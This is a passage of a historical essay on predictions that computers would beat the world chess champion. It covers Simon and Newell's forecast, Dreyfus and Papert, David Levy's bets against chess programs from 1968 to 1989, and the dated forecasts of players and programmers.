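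Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that the 1962 article was about whether people could find the combinations by following a set of rules, and that Simon didn't claim in it to have a strong program. Four months after that article, Newell, Shaw and Simon described the play of NSS and its rivals as mediocre, in an article that Dreyfus himself quoted. Papert was right on this point, because Simon had been much too optimistic but hadn't hidden bad results.

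Dreyfus also tried to explain why the programs were bad. He thought that strong players zero in on the promising part of the board without working through alternatives, and that a digital computer can't do this. There are too many lines for it to examine them all, he argued, and if it discards some, it may discard the best. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on such problems would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Papert objected that Dreyfus never asked whether a digital computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

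Papert was right about that, as Deep Blue later showed. Dreyfus was right that the championship was nowhere near, and his critique should have been persuasive on the ten-year date. He was also right that human selectivity was much harder to program than Simon and Newell expected, but wrong that a machine needed it to play well. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original sources on early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, considers Dreyfus the most substantive critic of those years and guesses that his critique would have been persuasive at the time.

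The best-remembered part of the story is the chess game Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack. He had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and Papert arranged for him to play the program. The AI newsletter SIGART printed the game with that quotation as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

The wording supports Dreyfus, since the sentence is in the present tense and Greenblatt hadn't started work when Dreyfus wrote it. But the claim was still factually doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum, a program by Alan Kotok and other MIT students was beating amateurs by 1962, though that depends on how weak a player can be and still count as an amateur. Dreyfus had also drawn a general conclusion about digital computers from the weakness of the programs he knew, so Papert had some reason to hold him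 to it.

Later retellings overstate Dreyfus's claim. *MacHack Attack* (Wall, 2008) states that he claimed no program could beat even a ten-year-old. In the 1965 paper, he reported that one ten-year-old had beaten one program in 1960, while his claim about programs in general concerned amateur chess.

Accounts of the game itself also differ. Papert wrote that the machine had "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus, while Simon, as quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning two weak players. It was one game against a philosopher not known for his chess, so it's hardly evidence about the world championship.

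### Simon's later explanations

In the Omni interview, published in June 1994, Simon said he had been "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of ten. Deep Blue had not yet played Kasparov, so this was a new forecast, for 1997. It was right to the year if Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov is enough to fulfill it.

Simon's "alibi" was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which hadn't come. He maintained that the other three predictions had come true on time. That is generous, at least for the theorem prediction. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, looked for a theorem that fit and could suggest nothing closer than a proof from 1996.

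Simon was still unapologetic after Deep Blue won. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a reference for the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. He added, "(Some people never seem to learn.)" The joke makes it hard to know how seriously to take the rest. If he meant it, he was judging the forecast by whether the event eventually happened and ignoring the ten-year deadline.

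Simon also said there was "no way to do it" with machines as slow as those of the 1950s, in a question-and-answer piece that Vox (2003), in *Article*, reposted from Astrobiology Magazine. The magazine compiled the piece from his earlier remarks after his death, so it's unclear when he said this. Berliner remembers him arguing that science needs such predictions because they galvanise people towards important goals.

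These explanations don't fit together well. If the machines were too slow, more work on the programs would not have been enough. If the aim was to inspire people, the date was more of a target than an estimate, though Simon and Newell had presented it as a prediction based on the rate of progress.

Gobet says that Simon was pleased when Deep Blue won, but disappointed that it relied mainly on brute force.

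### Would more effort have saved the date?

More effort would certainly have helped. Starting from nothing, Greenblatt's group built a program that played like a respectable club player in well under a year, with better debugging tools than earlier programmers had. Papert thought the first chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, and that many experiments people called failures had received less work than goes into a new programming language. A few more people like Greenblatt could probably have produced a program like Mac Hack several years earlier.

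The forecast could come true only if somebody built a champion program, and Simon and Newell didn't put in that effort themselves. Simon told Omni that they had been studying how people play chess, not how a computer could play it. Newell turned to the limitations that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). Dreyfus reported in 1965 that their program NSS had not improved in five years.

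Even if a program like Mac Hack had existed in 1960, it would have been about a thousand rating points short of the world champion, and it's hard to see how money could have closed that gap by 1967. The approach that eventually worked needed much faster hardware. Deep Blue was about a hundred times as fast as the machine that Shannon had called very optimistic in 1950.

In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata gave more credit to chess knowledge. They argued that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled between the two Kasparov matches, which is worth less than one extra ply, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. This reasonably explains one year's progress, but the slower 1996 machine was already examining billions of positions per move, and nobody could have bought a comparable machine in the 1960s.

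The other route was to make programs as selective as masters, so that slow machines would be enough. Nobody knew how to do this, and more money doesn't reliably solve that kind of problem. For comparison, Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and good translation was still a long way off. Berliner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on humanlike chess analysis at Carnegie Mellon, eventually concluded that there had been no hope of a program playing in the human style until neural networks could learn.

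The alibi also adds a condition that Simon and Newell left out in 1957. They based the ten years on the existing pace of research, and the only exception they made was if the rules barred a computer from competing. Their forecast was wrong as written, though a reader in November 1967 could fairly have called it untested if they had added "provided that work on computer chess increases greatly".

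## David Levy's bets against the programs, 1968 to 1989

Simon and Newell lost no money when the deadline for their ten-year chess forecast passed in November 1967. In August 1968 John McCarthy, a Stanford professor, made another ten-year forecast about chess, and David Levy, a young chess player, asked him to bet on it.

David Levy was 23, the reigning Scottish chess champion, and taught programming at Glasgow University. In August 1968 he went to an annual workshop in Edinburgh run by Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls beating John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party there. McCarthy answered that a program would beat Levy within ten years. A few weeks earlier Levy had easily beaten Alan Kotok's MIT program, and he thought McCarthy didn't realise how hard chess was. He offered to bet £500,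 more than half his yearly earnings of £895. McCarthy called across the room to Michie, who asked for half of the bet.

They agreed by handshake, and never in writing, that Levy would win the bet if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978.

Levy became an international master, the title below grandmaster, in 1969, and his international rating in 1978 was about 2360. A player at that level scores about one point in every five games against a world championship contender rated 2600. McCarthy's forecast was therefore much more modest than Simon and Newell's, and its deadline was almost eleven years after theirs.

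### The stakes and the bettors

Three more agreements raised the total. Seymour Papert, who had arranged the game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, joined the bet at another of Michie's workshops. Edward Kozdrowicki, who helped write the chess program COKO, joined at an American computer tournament. In about 1974 Michie asked to double his share. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop.

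| Bettor | Joined | Final stake | Paid Levy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 | yes |
| Donald Michie | 1968 | £500 | yes |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | yes |
| Edward Kozdrowicki | 1971 or later | £250 | no |

The last column comes from a letter Levy wrote in February 1979, which the Chessprogramming wiki reprints on its *David Levy* page. He wrote that three of the four had paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki had not paid despite several telephone calls and letters. By these figures, Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

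Accounts differ about what the bet was. J. R. Douglas, who helped connect the computer for the deciding match, wrote in Byte's *Life with Your Computer* (1978) that McCarthy and Michie had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, and that Levy bet £1,250 against them in 1968. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* gives the same account. But Levy's own accounts, published in 1982 and recorded in 2005, say only that McCarthy expected a program to beat Levy.

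Byte's version is the earliest of these, and the two researchers may have said more at the party than Levy remembered. But Byte gets the original stake wrong, and in both its version and Levy's, the money depended on Levy's own results. Byte's version is therefore poor evidence that McCarthy predicted a computer champion by 1978.

The confusion over the money probably arose because the figure 1,250 appears in both dollars and pounds. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, value the original £500 at $1,250, and the total later reached £1,250. Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, combines the two figures and describes the £500 as about "£1250 in today's money". The Chessprogramming wiki lists Michie among those who joined later, although Levy says that Michie took half of the bet on the first evening.

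### The challenge matches

For most of the ten years, there was no program worth Levy's playing. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as seeing no point in a formal match before 1977, when Chess 4.5 began doing well. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote the program and raised its version number as they improved it.

Levy played Chess 4.5 in Pittsburgh on 1 April 1977. He won the first game of the two-game match, so he could no longer lose the match, and they didn't play the second. Byte also lists two-game matches in late 1977 and early 1978 against Chess 4.6, Duke University's Duchess, Greenblatt's MIT program and the Soviet program Kaissa, with Levy winning the first game of each. Ginger_GM counts only three matches before the final one. By 2005 Levy had forgotten playing Kaissa.

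The deciding match took place at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto from 26 August to 4 September 1978. Levy played from a glass booth, while Chess 4.7 ran on a Control Data supercomputer in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone. The match was scheduled for six games, but Levy needed only three points to win the bet, because a tie would not count as a defeat. Experts at the match expected him to win the first three games.

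Levy nearly lost the first game. While he spent nine and a half minutes on a pawn move, the program kept calculating and found a knight sacrifice that broke open his king's position. Levy later said he would have resigned at once against a human master. But he trusted himself to outplay a machine in the endgame, and he drew after 64 moves.

Levy won the next two games with quiet play and then needed only a draw. He decided to try sharp play in game 4, using a risky opening that Josef Smolij, a local speed player, had been teaching him on the pavements of Yonge Street. Smolij called it the "Smash-Crash" Gambit. The program kept its extra pawn and won in 56 moves. Smolij complained that the gambit was for use against people, not machines. Byte describes the game as the first computer victory over a master in tournament-level play.

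Levy went back to quiet play in game 5 and won the match 3½–1½, as the game scores in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* confirm. Levy says he and the program didn't play the sixth game. Ginger_GM says the computer's team defaulted it, which would make the score 4½–1½.

Levy scored 70% against Chess 4.7, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. He thought the true gap was at least 200, since he had thrown away game 4. The ratings suggested a much bigger gap of about 480 points. Levy put himself at about 2510 on the American scale, and Byte gives the program 2030 after 31 tournament games, presumably on the same scale. With that gap, Levy's expected score was 4.7 out of 5. Five games are too few to show whether Chess 4.7 was better than its rating or scored well by chance.

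The terms of the bet were also loose. Game 3 began on 2 September, so Levy led only 1½–½ when August ended. If Chess 4.7 had come back to win, the bettors would have had to decide whether to count a match that started before the deadline and finished after it. A rule based on a single game would have caused a similar argument, because the program's one win also came in September.

### Playing quiet positions

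Levy had designed his style of play for this kind of opponent. He first checked that the program had no trick, perhaps three to seven moves long, that would win material, then made moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to find by searching. The program would play whatever looked best at the moment, and eventually it would weaken a square or move a piece away from where Levy intended to attack.

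Levy also studied how individual programs played. In a 1979 interview in Omni magazine, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he describes the Pittsburgh game. In one common opening, the Northwestern program tended to exchange knights because this left its opponent with an isolated pawn, which its evaluation function counted as a weakness. The weakness hardly matters in that opening, and the exchange gives the opponent more pawns in the centre. Levy played a slightly inferior move to take the program out of its prepared openings, expecting it to make the exchange, and it did.

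Levy had used much the same approach in an earlier exhibition against several programs at once. Creative Computing (1977) reports that he got the programs away from their prepared moves as soon as possible and kept the positions fairly closed.

In a paper quoted by Keene (1989) in *Computer slayer*, Michie reported that Levy called his style "do nothing — but do it very well". Michie thought it worked poorly against human masters but very well against programs. A stronger player who knew less about computers might be tempted into tactics and get lost in the complications. Michie gives the example of Dominic Lawson, a former county player of about 2250 strength, whom Levy coached for about an hour before a 30-minute game against Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. Lawson put the program in serious danger, but ran short of time and lost.

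Levy's background affected what the bet measured. The chess column *The Kibitzer* notes that he was a relatively inactive international master who knew more about computer chess than most masters. His inactivity would have helped the programs, but his knowledge seems to have mattered more in 1978. Another master with the same rating might well have lost to a program several years before Levy did.

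### The second bet and the defeat

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Levy declined to renew the bet for another ten years because the programs were improving, but agreed to five. He and Dan McCracken, who wrote popular books on the Fortran programming language, each staked $1,000 on the new bet. In February 1979 Levy also played an exhibition game against Chess 4.8 in Hamburg for German television. He chose another sharp opening, and they drew after 89 moves.

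The five-year bet ended in 1984 with a match against Cray Blitz, which had won the world computer championship the year before. Levy prepared seriously with Danny Kopec, another international master, and remembers winning 4–0 with perhaps one game forfeited. The Chessprogramming wiki says Cray Blitz lost two of the games through hardware failures, so those two results don't measure how well it played. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the program, didn't think it could have won the match anyway.

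Levy made no more bets, but he offered a prize to any team that could beat him, with $1,000 from himself and $4,000 from Omni. In 2005 he recalled setting up the prize after the Cray Blitz match and intending it to last for the rest of his life. Byte had already reported a $5,000 prize with a five-year limit in December 1978, so he had probably forgotten the order of events.

Deep Thought won the prize in London on 12 and 13 December 1989, beating Levy 4–0. Levy hadn't played serious competitive chess for more than ten years, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* attributes the score partly to blunders from lack of practice. But Levy said that the program was stronger than he had been at his best, and that he had predicted 4–0 beforehand. Peter Jansen, who operated Deep Thought, reported that the bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favoured Levy.

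McCarthy expected a program to beat Levy by 1978, so he was about eleven years too early. The error could be a little smaller, because Levy recalls no serious challengers between Cray Blitz and the Deep Thought team.

### From science fiction to certainty

In 1973 Levy thought that no program would become an international master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He thought this because he had seen hardly any new ideas in the field for more than twenty years. He also wrote that he would still win his bet if it ran for another ten years.

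A game at the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, began to change Levy's mind. While commentating, he told the audience he would be very surprised if an American program gave up a piece for a long-term positional advantage. The program then did so. In the 1978 match he saw much more closely how far the programs had come.

By the time of the Omni interview, Levy was "absolutely sure" that a computer would become world champion "in due course", though he admitted that ten years earlier he would have called this nonsense. In 1973 he had been waiting for new ideas, but in 1979 he expected faster machines to be enough. He thought it almost inevitable that within a decade computers would be a hundred thousand to a million times faster, and that the best players would lose to sheer computing power.

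That estimate of speed was much too high for chess machines. Levy said the best programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions per move. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes, at 126 million a second, which was some 11,000 times as many. The champion lost to a machine with much less computing power than Levy had expected machines to have by 1989.

Nobody can score Levy's 1979 opinion the way they can score McCarthy's, because "in due course" isn't a date. Levy gave dates later, in a 1986 extrapolation and a 1989 survey answer. His 1973 opinion is easier to score. He was wrong about the champion, and Deep Thought reached the strength of an international master at least ten years before 2000. But he was narrowly right that he would have survived a twenty-year bet.

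### What a bet shows about a belief

A bet makes the two sides agree on a rule and a date, and being wrong costs money. Levy recalls that McCarthy sent a friendly letter with the cheque, explaining that he had expected an intelligent program to win and didn't mind losing when all the progress had come from brute force. Like Simon's alibi, this explanation added a condition that wasn't in the original forecast, but the bet had no exception for unintelligent programs, so McCarthy still had to pay.

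The odds say less than people tend to assume. Suppose both sides stake an amount S, and Levy believes that he has a probability p of winning. His average gain is

pS − (1 − p)S = (2p − 1)S

which is positive whenever p is above ½. Levy would have profited on average by taking the bet at 51% or at 99%, and the same goes for McCarthy on the other side. All that an even bet shows is that each of them thought he was more likely to win than lose. If Levy had instead offered to risk £500 to win £56, he would have needed to be about 90% sure just to break even, and accepting those odds would have said much more about his confidence.

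The size of the stake is a little more evidence of Levy's confidence. When £500 is most of a year's pay, losing it hurts more than winning it helps. For example, someone whose savings equal Levy's salary of £895, and who values each doubling of their money equally, should want at least a 65% chance of winning before accepting. Levy says he was completely certain, and the bet is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. McCarthy, a Stanford professor, could presumably lose his £250 more easily, so his acceptance is weaker evidence of what he believed.

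Offers that people turn down can be more informative than bets they accept. Papert told Levy that he would bet on five years instead of ten, so he apparently thought it more likely than not that a program would beat Levy by about 1974. Levy refused because he thought those terms were unfair to Papert. In 1979 Levy accepted a five-year bet but refused a ten-year one. If he was choosing purely on the odds, he thought he would probably remain unbeaten until 1984 but wasn't confident about 1989. That forecast was surprisingly good, and much better than his statements about science fiction. However, he may have refused the ten-year bet for other reasons, such as having just retired from competitive play.

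A person is also an inconsistent measure of progress. Levy studied his opponents, aged and got out of practice, so "good enough to beat Levy" meant something different in 1989 than in 1978. A fixed rating would have been a steadier target. Levy also affected the progress he was betting against. He thought the publicity had encouraged programmers to try to beat him, and he helped run the tournaments where they exchanged ideas, which he considered the main reason programs kept improving.

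The result of a bet also does not show how close it was. McCarthy would have lost the same £250 if the best program of 1978 had been no stronger than Mac Hack. But while Levy was winning, programs gained about 70 rating points a year, from 1239 for Mac Hack after its first tournament in 1967 to 2030 for Chess 4.7.

Levy learned from his own bets that one win was a poor guide to the next few years. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that within a year they couldn't make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly. They paid him in 1975 and admitted that they hadn't been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the Kaissa team, for a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and about a year later he heard that he had lost. Ken Thompson, a programmer who had heard Levy talk about the same ending in 1974, remembers telling him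 that a computer could store the right answer for every position in a table instead of searching for it. Levy replied that it would take too many plies, though looking up an answer in a table requires no searching ahead.

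## What chess players and computer scientists expected

Unlike Levy and McCarthy, most people who gave an opinion about a computer champion had no money at stake. They were answering an interviewer or talking after a tournament, and many never gave a date. Many people still sum up these opinions as Rocks did in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a New Zealand newspaper column of February 1989. He wrote that each chess writer who said "never" had found out that never is a very long time, and that programmers had been wildly optimistic.

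There is some truth in this, but programmers disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with the players.

### What the players said

In early 1963 three Soviet grandmasters went on Moscow television to discuss whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. The chess historian Winter reprints a report of the programme in *Chess and Computers*. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said that a machine could no more outplay a person than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. David Bronstein expected people and machines to have separate championships by 2000.

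Bronstein was right that computers would get their own world championship, which they did in 1974, but his prediction didn't address who would be stronger. Averbakh was too cautious by about ten years, because Deep Thought was already beating grandmasters in 1988. Smyslov later changed his mind. In 2004 he checked one of his favourite games with a computer, found one mistake after another, and said the computer could now outdo anyone.

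The Czech grandmaster Luděk Pachman supported his doubts with a calculation. BDG World's *Expert Opinion* (1994) quotes his 1963 book *Modern Chess Strategy*, which says that a machine looking seven moves ahead, with thirty alternatives each time, would need 10,000 years to choose a move. Pachman left out pruning and faster hardware. If he meant seven moves by each side, the search is 14 ply deep. With about 6 effective branches per ply after pruning, it covers 6^14, or roughly 78 billion, positions. Deep Blue could have examined that many in about ten minutes.

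I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg, two American chess writers, made a more careful forecast in the same year. They thought people would probably keep the championship "for centuries to come" unless somebody built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Their forecast wasn't wrong as written, because somebody did build such a machine, but they can't have expected it within 35 years.

Bobby Fischer, who became world champion in 1972, told a young reader of the magazine Boys' Life in August 1968 that he thought a computer could eventually become champion, because it couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the moon. Fischer, who had never played a computer, hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. The moon landing came eleven months later, and Deep Blue's win came almost 28 years after that.

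Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion for 13 years, was much keener on the idea. In an interview reprinted in January 1962, he said the time when machines would begin to play chess was "not far off". Programs already played legal chess, so he presumably meant good chess. In 1968 he told an audience in Vladimir that a successful chess machine might be almost as important in world history as the discovery of fire.

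He was still optimistic in 1977, when he watched the world computer championship in Toronto. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) quotes him as saying that computers have the advantages of being fast, remembering a great deal and not getting tired. Edward Lasker, who was 92 and had been the first master to play against a computer, disagreed: "Some thoughts you can't program." Shelby Lyman, a chess commentator on American television, said he had told people a program was stupid after watching it lose an endgame in 1972, but was now impressed.

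None of these players gave a year in which a computer would beat the champion, so their opinions are hard to compare with the programmers' forecasts, which usually included one.

### Kasparov's "No way" and "never"

Garry Kasparov made one forecast with a date, though it was about grandmasters in general. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), the Deep Thought team's article in Scientific American, describes a press conference in Paris in January 1988 at which somebody asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers.

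Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, ten months after Kasparov had ruled out such a win for twelve years. It won five other games, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. Kasparov must have been thinking of serious games, because Chess 4.6 had beaten the grandmaster Robert Hübner at blitz in 1977.

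Kasparov couldn't have seen Deep Thought play at its full speed of 750,000 positions per second in January 1988, because it reached that speed only in August. But its predecessor, ChipTest, had won every game at the 1987 North American computer championship while searching more than 400,000 positions per second. Someone following the programs closely would have had reason to be less certain than Kasparov was.

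Kasparov was still confident after Larsen's loss. In 1989 an interviewer for the French magazine Jeux & Stratégie asked him whether a computer would one day be world champion, and mentioned that two top grandmasters had already lost to machines. "Ridiculous!" he said, adding, in Winter's translation, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

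This argument depends on the idea that winning at chess requires intuition and imagination. Bob Meadley, an Australian reader of Winter's column, saw the problem with it at the time. People had often described the former champion Capablanca's play as machine-like, and some champions had been dull, so Meadley asked why a program couldn't win through sound technique without originality.

Kasparov was sometimes less absolute. In October 1989 he easily beat an experimental version of Deep Thought in a two-game exhibition in New York. Soon afterwards he visited Harvard, where an IBM representative announced plans for a machine that would examine a billion moves per second. According to a 1 November item reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2015), Kasparov said that computers weren't yet a threat to the world champion, and that when they got strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find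 a way to deal with them. He was allowing for the possibility that machines would get much better, and in 1996 and 1997 he tried to do more or less what he had described.

### What the programmers said

Computer builders were making large claims before any computer could play a full game of chess. In January 1952 the British Chess Magazine reported that Richard Sprague, a designer of the 500-pound CRC-102 computer, said it could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, another computer builder, challenged him, offering to bet $1,000 that he could beat the machine over 20 games. Sprague's side declined because the machine was urgently needed for defence work.

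Thirty years later the programmers had real programs to judge by but still disagreed. In 1982 a magazine reported a conversation among participants in the North American Computer Chess Championship on the evening of the last round. Monroe Newborn, who wrote the program Ostrich, thought a computer might become world champion within five years. Mike Valvo, an American master who often commentated at these events, thought ten was more likely. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said fifteen. Ken Thompson thought it would take more than twenty years, and a few people said it would never happen. The most common view was that it would happen by 2000 or shortly after.

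Thompson, who co-created Belle, one of the strongest programs of the time, gave the latest date of anyone named. Valvo, the chess master, was more optimistic than Thompson or the Spracklens. One would expect the opposite if programmers were hopeful and players were sceptical.

The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts at the Association for Computing Machinery's 1984 conference disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. The chess program Belle had reached a rating of 2203 the year before, just above the threshold for a master. At that rating, it would have scored about one point in eleven against a contender for the title. Creative Computing (1984) reports that Belle and another program, Cray Blitz, had both beaten players rated over 2300 in tournament games. Marsland's *Blitz Blasts Best* reports that during a computer tournament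 at the same conference, Valvo now and then had to admit that a program's move was better than the one he had suggested.

By the end of 1988 the mood had changed. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team told a workshop in Orlando that he could build a single-chip chess machine that searched 3 million positions per second. He expected a thousand of these processors working together to be 300 times as fast as one, searching 900 million positions per second. According to Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"*, Hsu pointed out that Belle had reached master strength at 160,000 positions per second and Deep Thought had reached grandmaster strength at 700,000, and he questioned how much more speed a machine would need to beat the world champion. The participants didn't agree on when or whether computers would match the best players, but Marsland noticed "a sense of inevitability".

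Several programmers and computer scientists then gave dates. Hans Berliner predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks calls him the head of the Deep Thought project, but Hsu and colleagues say the professors working on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon had no connection with their team. Berliner's own machine was Hitech, so he was predicting a rival's success. COMPUTE! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the ACM predicted a computer world champion within four years. It printed the forecast next to the news that Kasparov had just beaten Deep Thought.

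John McCarthy, who had lost his ten-year bet with Levy in 1978, made another ten-year forecast in June 1989. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), he wrote that it seemed plausible that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would "make possible within the next ten years" a program able to beat the champion under normal match conditions. He thought it would probably use special chess hardware. Deep Blue did use such hardware, and it beat the champion two years before McCarthy's deadline. McCarthy also specified a match, which most people didn't do, but he risked little by saying only that the result seemed plausible.

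### Two opinions from the same people

By May 1990 Ken Thompson had abandoned his estimate of "more than twenty years" and wrote in the preface to a book on computer chess that defeating the world champion was "in sight" (Thompson, 1990). The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, wrote in their foreword that it might "still take a few years to defeat Kasparov", but that people would inevitably have to concede.

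A year later both editors sounded much less confident. They were on a panel with Hsu and two others at an AI conference in Sydney. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) contains the panelists' statements. Schaeffer thought conventional methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He said it was still very easy to set up a position that a program didn't understand at all, even on a machine a thousand times faster.

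Schaeffer's two statements can be reconciled, since the foreword was about fast hardware combined with sophisticated software and the panel statement was only about conventional methods. The occasions also differed. The foreword introduced a book about the field's progress, while at the conference he was arguing that computer chess had become engineering instead of science, and that more people should work on learning and on better ways of representing knowledge. Predicting a long wait for conventional programs suited that argument, but he wasn't hoping for one, since he also said that AI would benefit if the champion lost sooner rather than later.

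Marsland was more precise. He expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within twenty-five, by 2016. Nobody has played such a match, so strictly speaking that part of the forecast remains open, although by 2016 there was no doubt that the computer would win. He also expected the champion to lose at first because of lapses in concentration, and people later to accept the result as they had accepted that trains are faster than runners. Kasparov's collapse in the last game of 1997 and Kramnik's blunders in 2002 and 2006 fit the prediction about lapses well.

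### The Edmonton survey

The largest collection of dated forecasts comes from the world computer championship in Edmonton, Canada, in May 1989. Levy and Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, and Jay Whitley summarised them in the March 1993 newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). The 43 respondents, whom Whitley describes as computer science experts and strong human players, were asked in what year a chess program would be able to defeat the human world champion.

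The mean answer was 2005, leaving out anyone who didn't give a year. The median looked to Whitley like about 2000. He listed five answers by name:

| Respondent | Background | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | designer of Deep Thought's chess chip | 1994 |
| Larry Kaufman | international master and programmer | 1995 |
| Robert Hyatt | co-author of Cray Blitz | 2000 |
| David Levy | international master who had taught programming | 2014 |
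| David Cahlander | engineer at Control Data | never |

The median is a better average than the mean here, because a few late answers can pull the mean up and "never" can't be included in it as a number. Suppose three of the 43 had said "never". Leaving them out gives a mean of 2005, but counting them as 2100 would raise it to almost 2012. The median would hardly move, because it only matters that those answers are later than the middle one. By the median, the group did well. Its prediction was about three years late, at a time when Kasparov was saying "never" and Berliner was saying three years.

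Whitley's figures combine the computer scientists and the players, so they don't show whether the two groups gave different answers. The named answers don't divide simply by group. The one "never" came from an engineer at the company whose computers had run the Northwestern program against Levy, and the two international masters' predictions were 19 years apart.

Even separate averages would be weak evidence of what chess players in general expected, because the respondents were attending a computer chess event. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 24 teams from 9 countries and several strong players who commentated, including Levy, Valvo, Danny Kopec and the Canadian champion Kevin Spraggett. Levy, Valvo and Kopec had all been involved with chess programs for years. Grandmasters who dismissed computer chess were unlikely to be in Edmonton to answer the questionnaire. Deep Thought also won all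 five of its games there, which could have led some respondents to predict earlier dates.

The question was also ambiguous, as readers of the newsgroup noticed within hours. Don Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant winning a match or a single game. Hyatt, who had answered the survey, remembered the question as being about a match that would make a computer world champion, if FIDE allowed it. Some other respondents may have read it differently.

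Three readers gave separate dates for the two events.

| Newsgroup reader, March 1993 | One game | A match |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Eassa | 1993 | 2003 |
| Don Wedding | 1996 | 2020 |
| Paul Rubin | 1996 | never |

Wedding and Rubin correctly predicted the year of the first tournament-speed win. But all three expected at least ten years between a computer's first win in a game against the champion and its first win in a match, and the real gap was 15 months. Rubin said "never" for the match because he didn't see why a champion who had lost a game to a machine would ever agree to play a match against one. Another reader, Abhay Thorat, thought the champion would do it for money, "lots & lots of it".

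In 1985, Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach 2400 on the American rating scale by the end of 1990, and Hitech did so about a year early. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion status, either by rating or by winning a match, by the end of 1995. He defined the event more precisely than the survey did, but despite his earlier success, he lost by 16 months.

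### What each group could see

Players mostly judged programs by their games, where the mistakes were easy to see and often ridiculous. Harry Golombek, a chess writer and player, published one of his games against a computer in The Times in January 1981. In a lost position, the computer switched back and forth between candidate moves for 29 minutes and 44 seconds, then played on for ten more moves until it was checkmated. A person who played like this would understand very little about chess, and it was natural to think the same of a machine.

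Stronger players also had a more specific reason. Rocks explains that faster programs get better at tactics, but tactics decide fewer games as players get stronger. On this view, Larsen lost to Deep Thought because he grew impatient and tried to beat it at calculation, the one thing it did better than he did.

Winter gives an example of what the programs seemed to lack. In 1936 Alekhine resigned a game to Capablanca in a position where nothing was about to happen. Capablanca's notes explain that he would have won by moving a bishop to a better diagonal, advancing a pawn, bringing his king across and then taking a knight on a long trip to the middle of the board. The plan needs at least eight moves by White, or 15 ply, before it wins any material. Rocks gives Deep Thought's average depth as 10 moves, presumably counting each side's moves separately. A program searching to that depth could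 play every move of the plan only by luck or because its evaluation function happened to score the positions along the way highly.

Engineers looked instead at search speed and its effect on playing strength. Rocks says that the top programs of the late 1970s considered about 4,000 positions per second, and Deep Thought considered 700,000, or 175 times as many. Hsu and colleagues were planning another increase of more than a thousandfold. They had seen that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. At about 6 branches per ply, a thousandfold increase in speed allows nearly four more plies. They wrote that the speed alone "might well" make the next machine stronger than any human in history. They expected it to play its first game in 1992.

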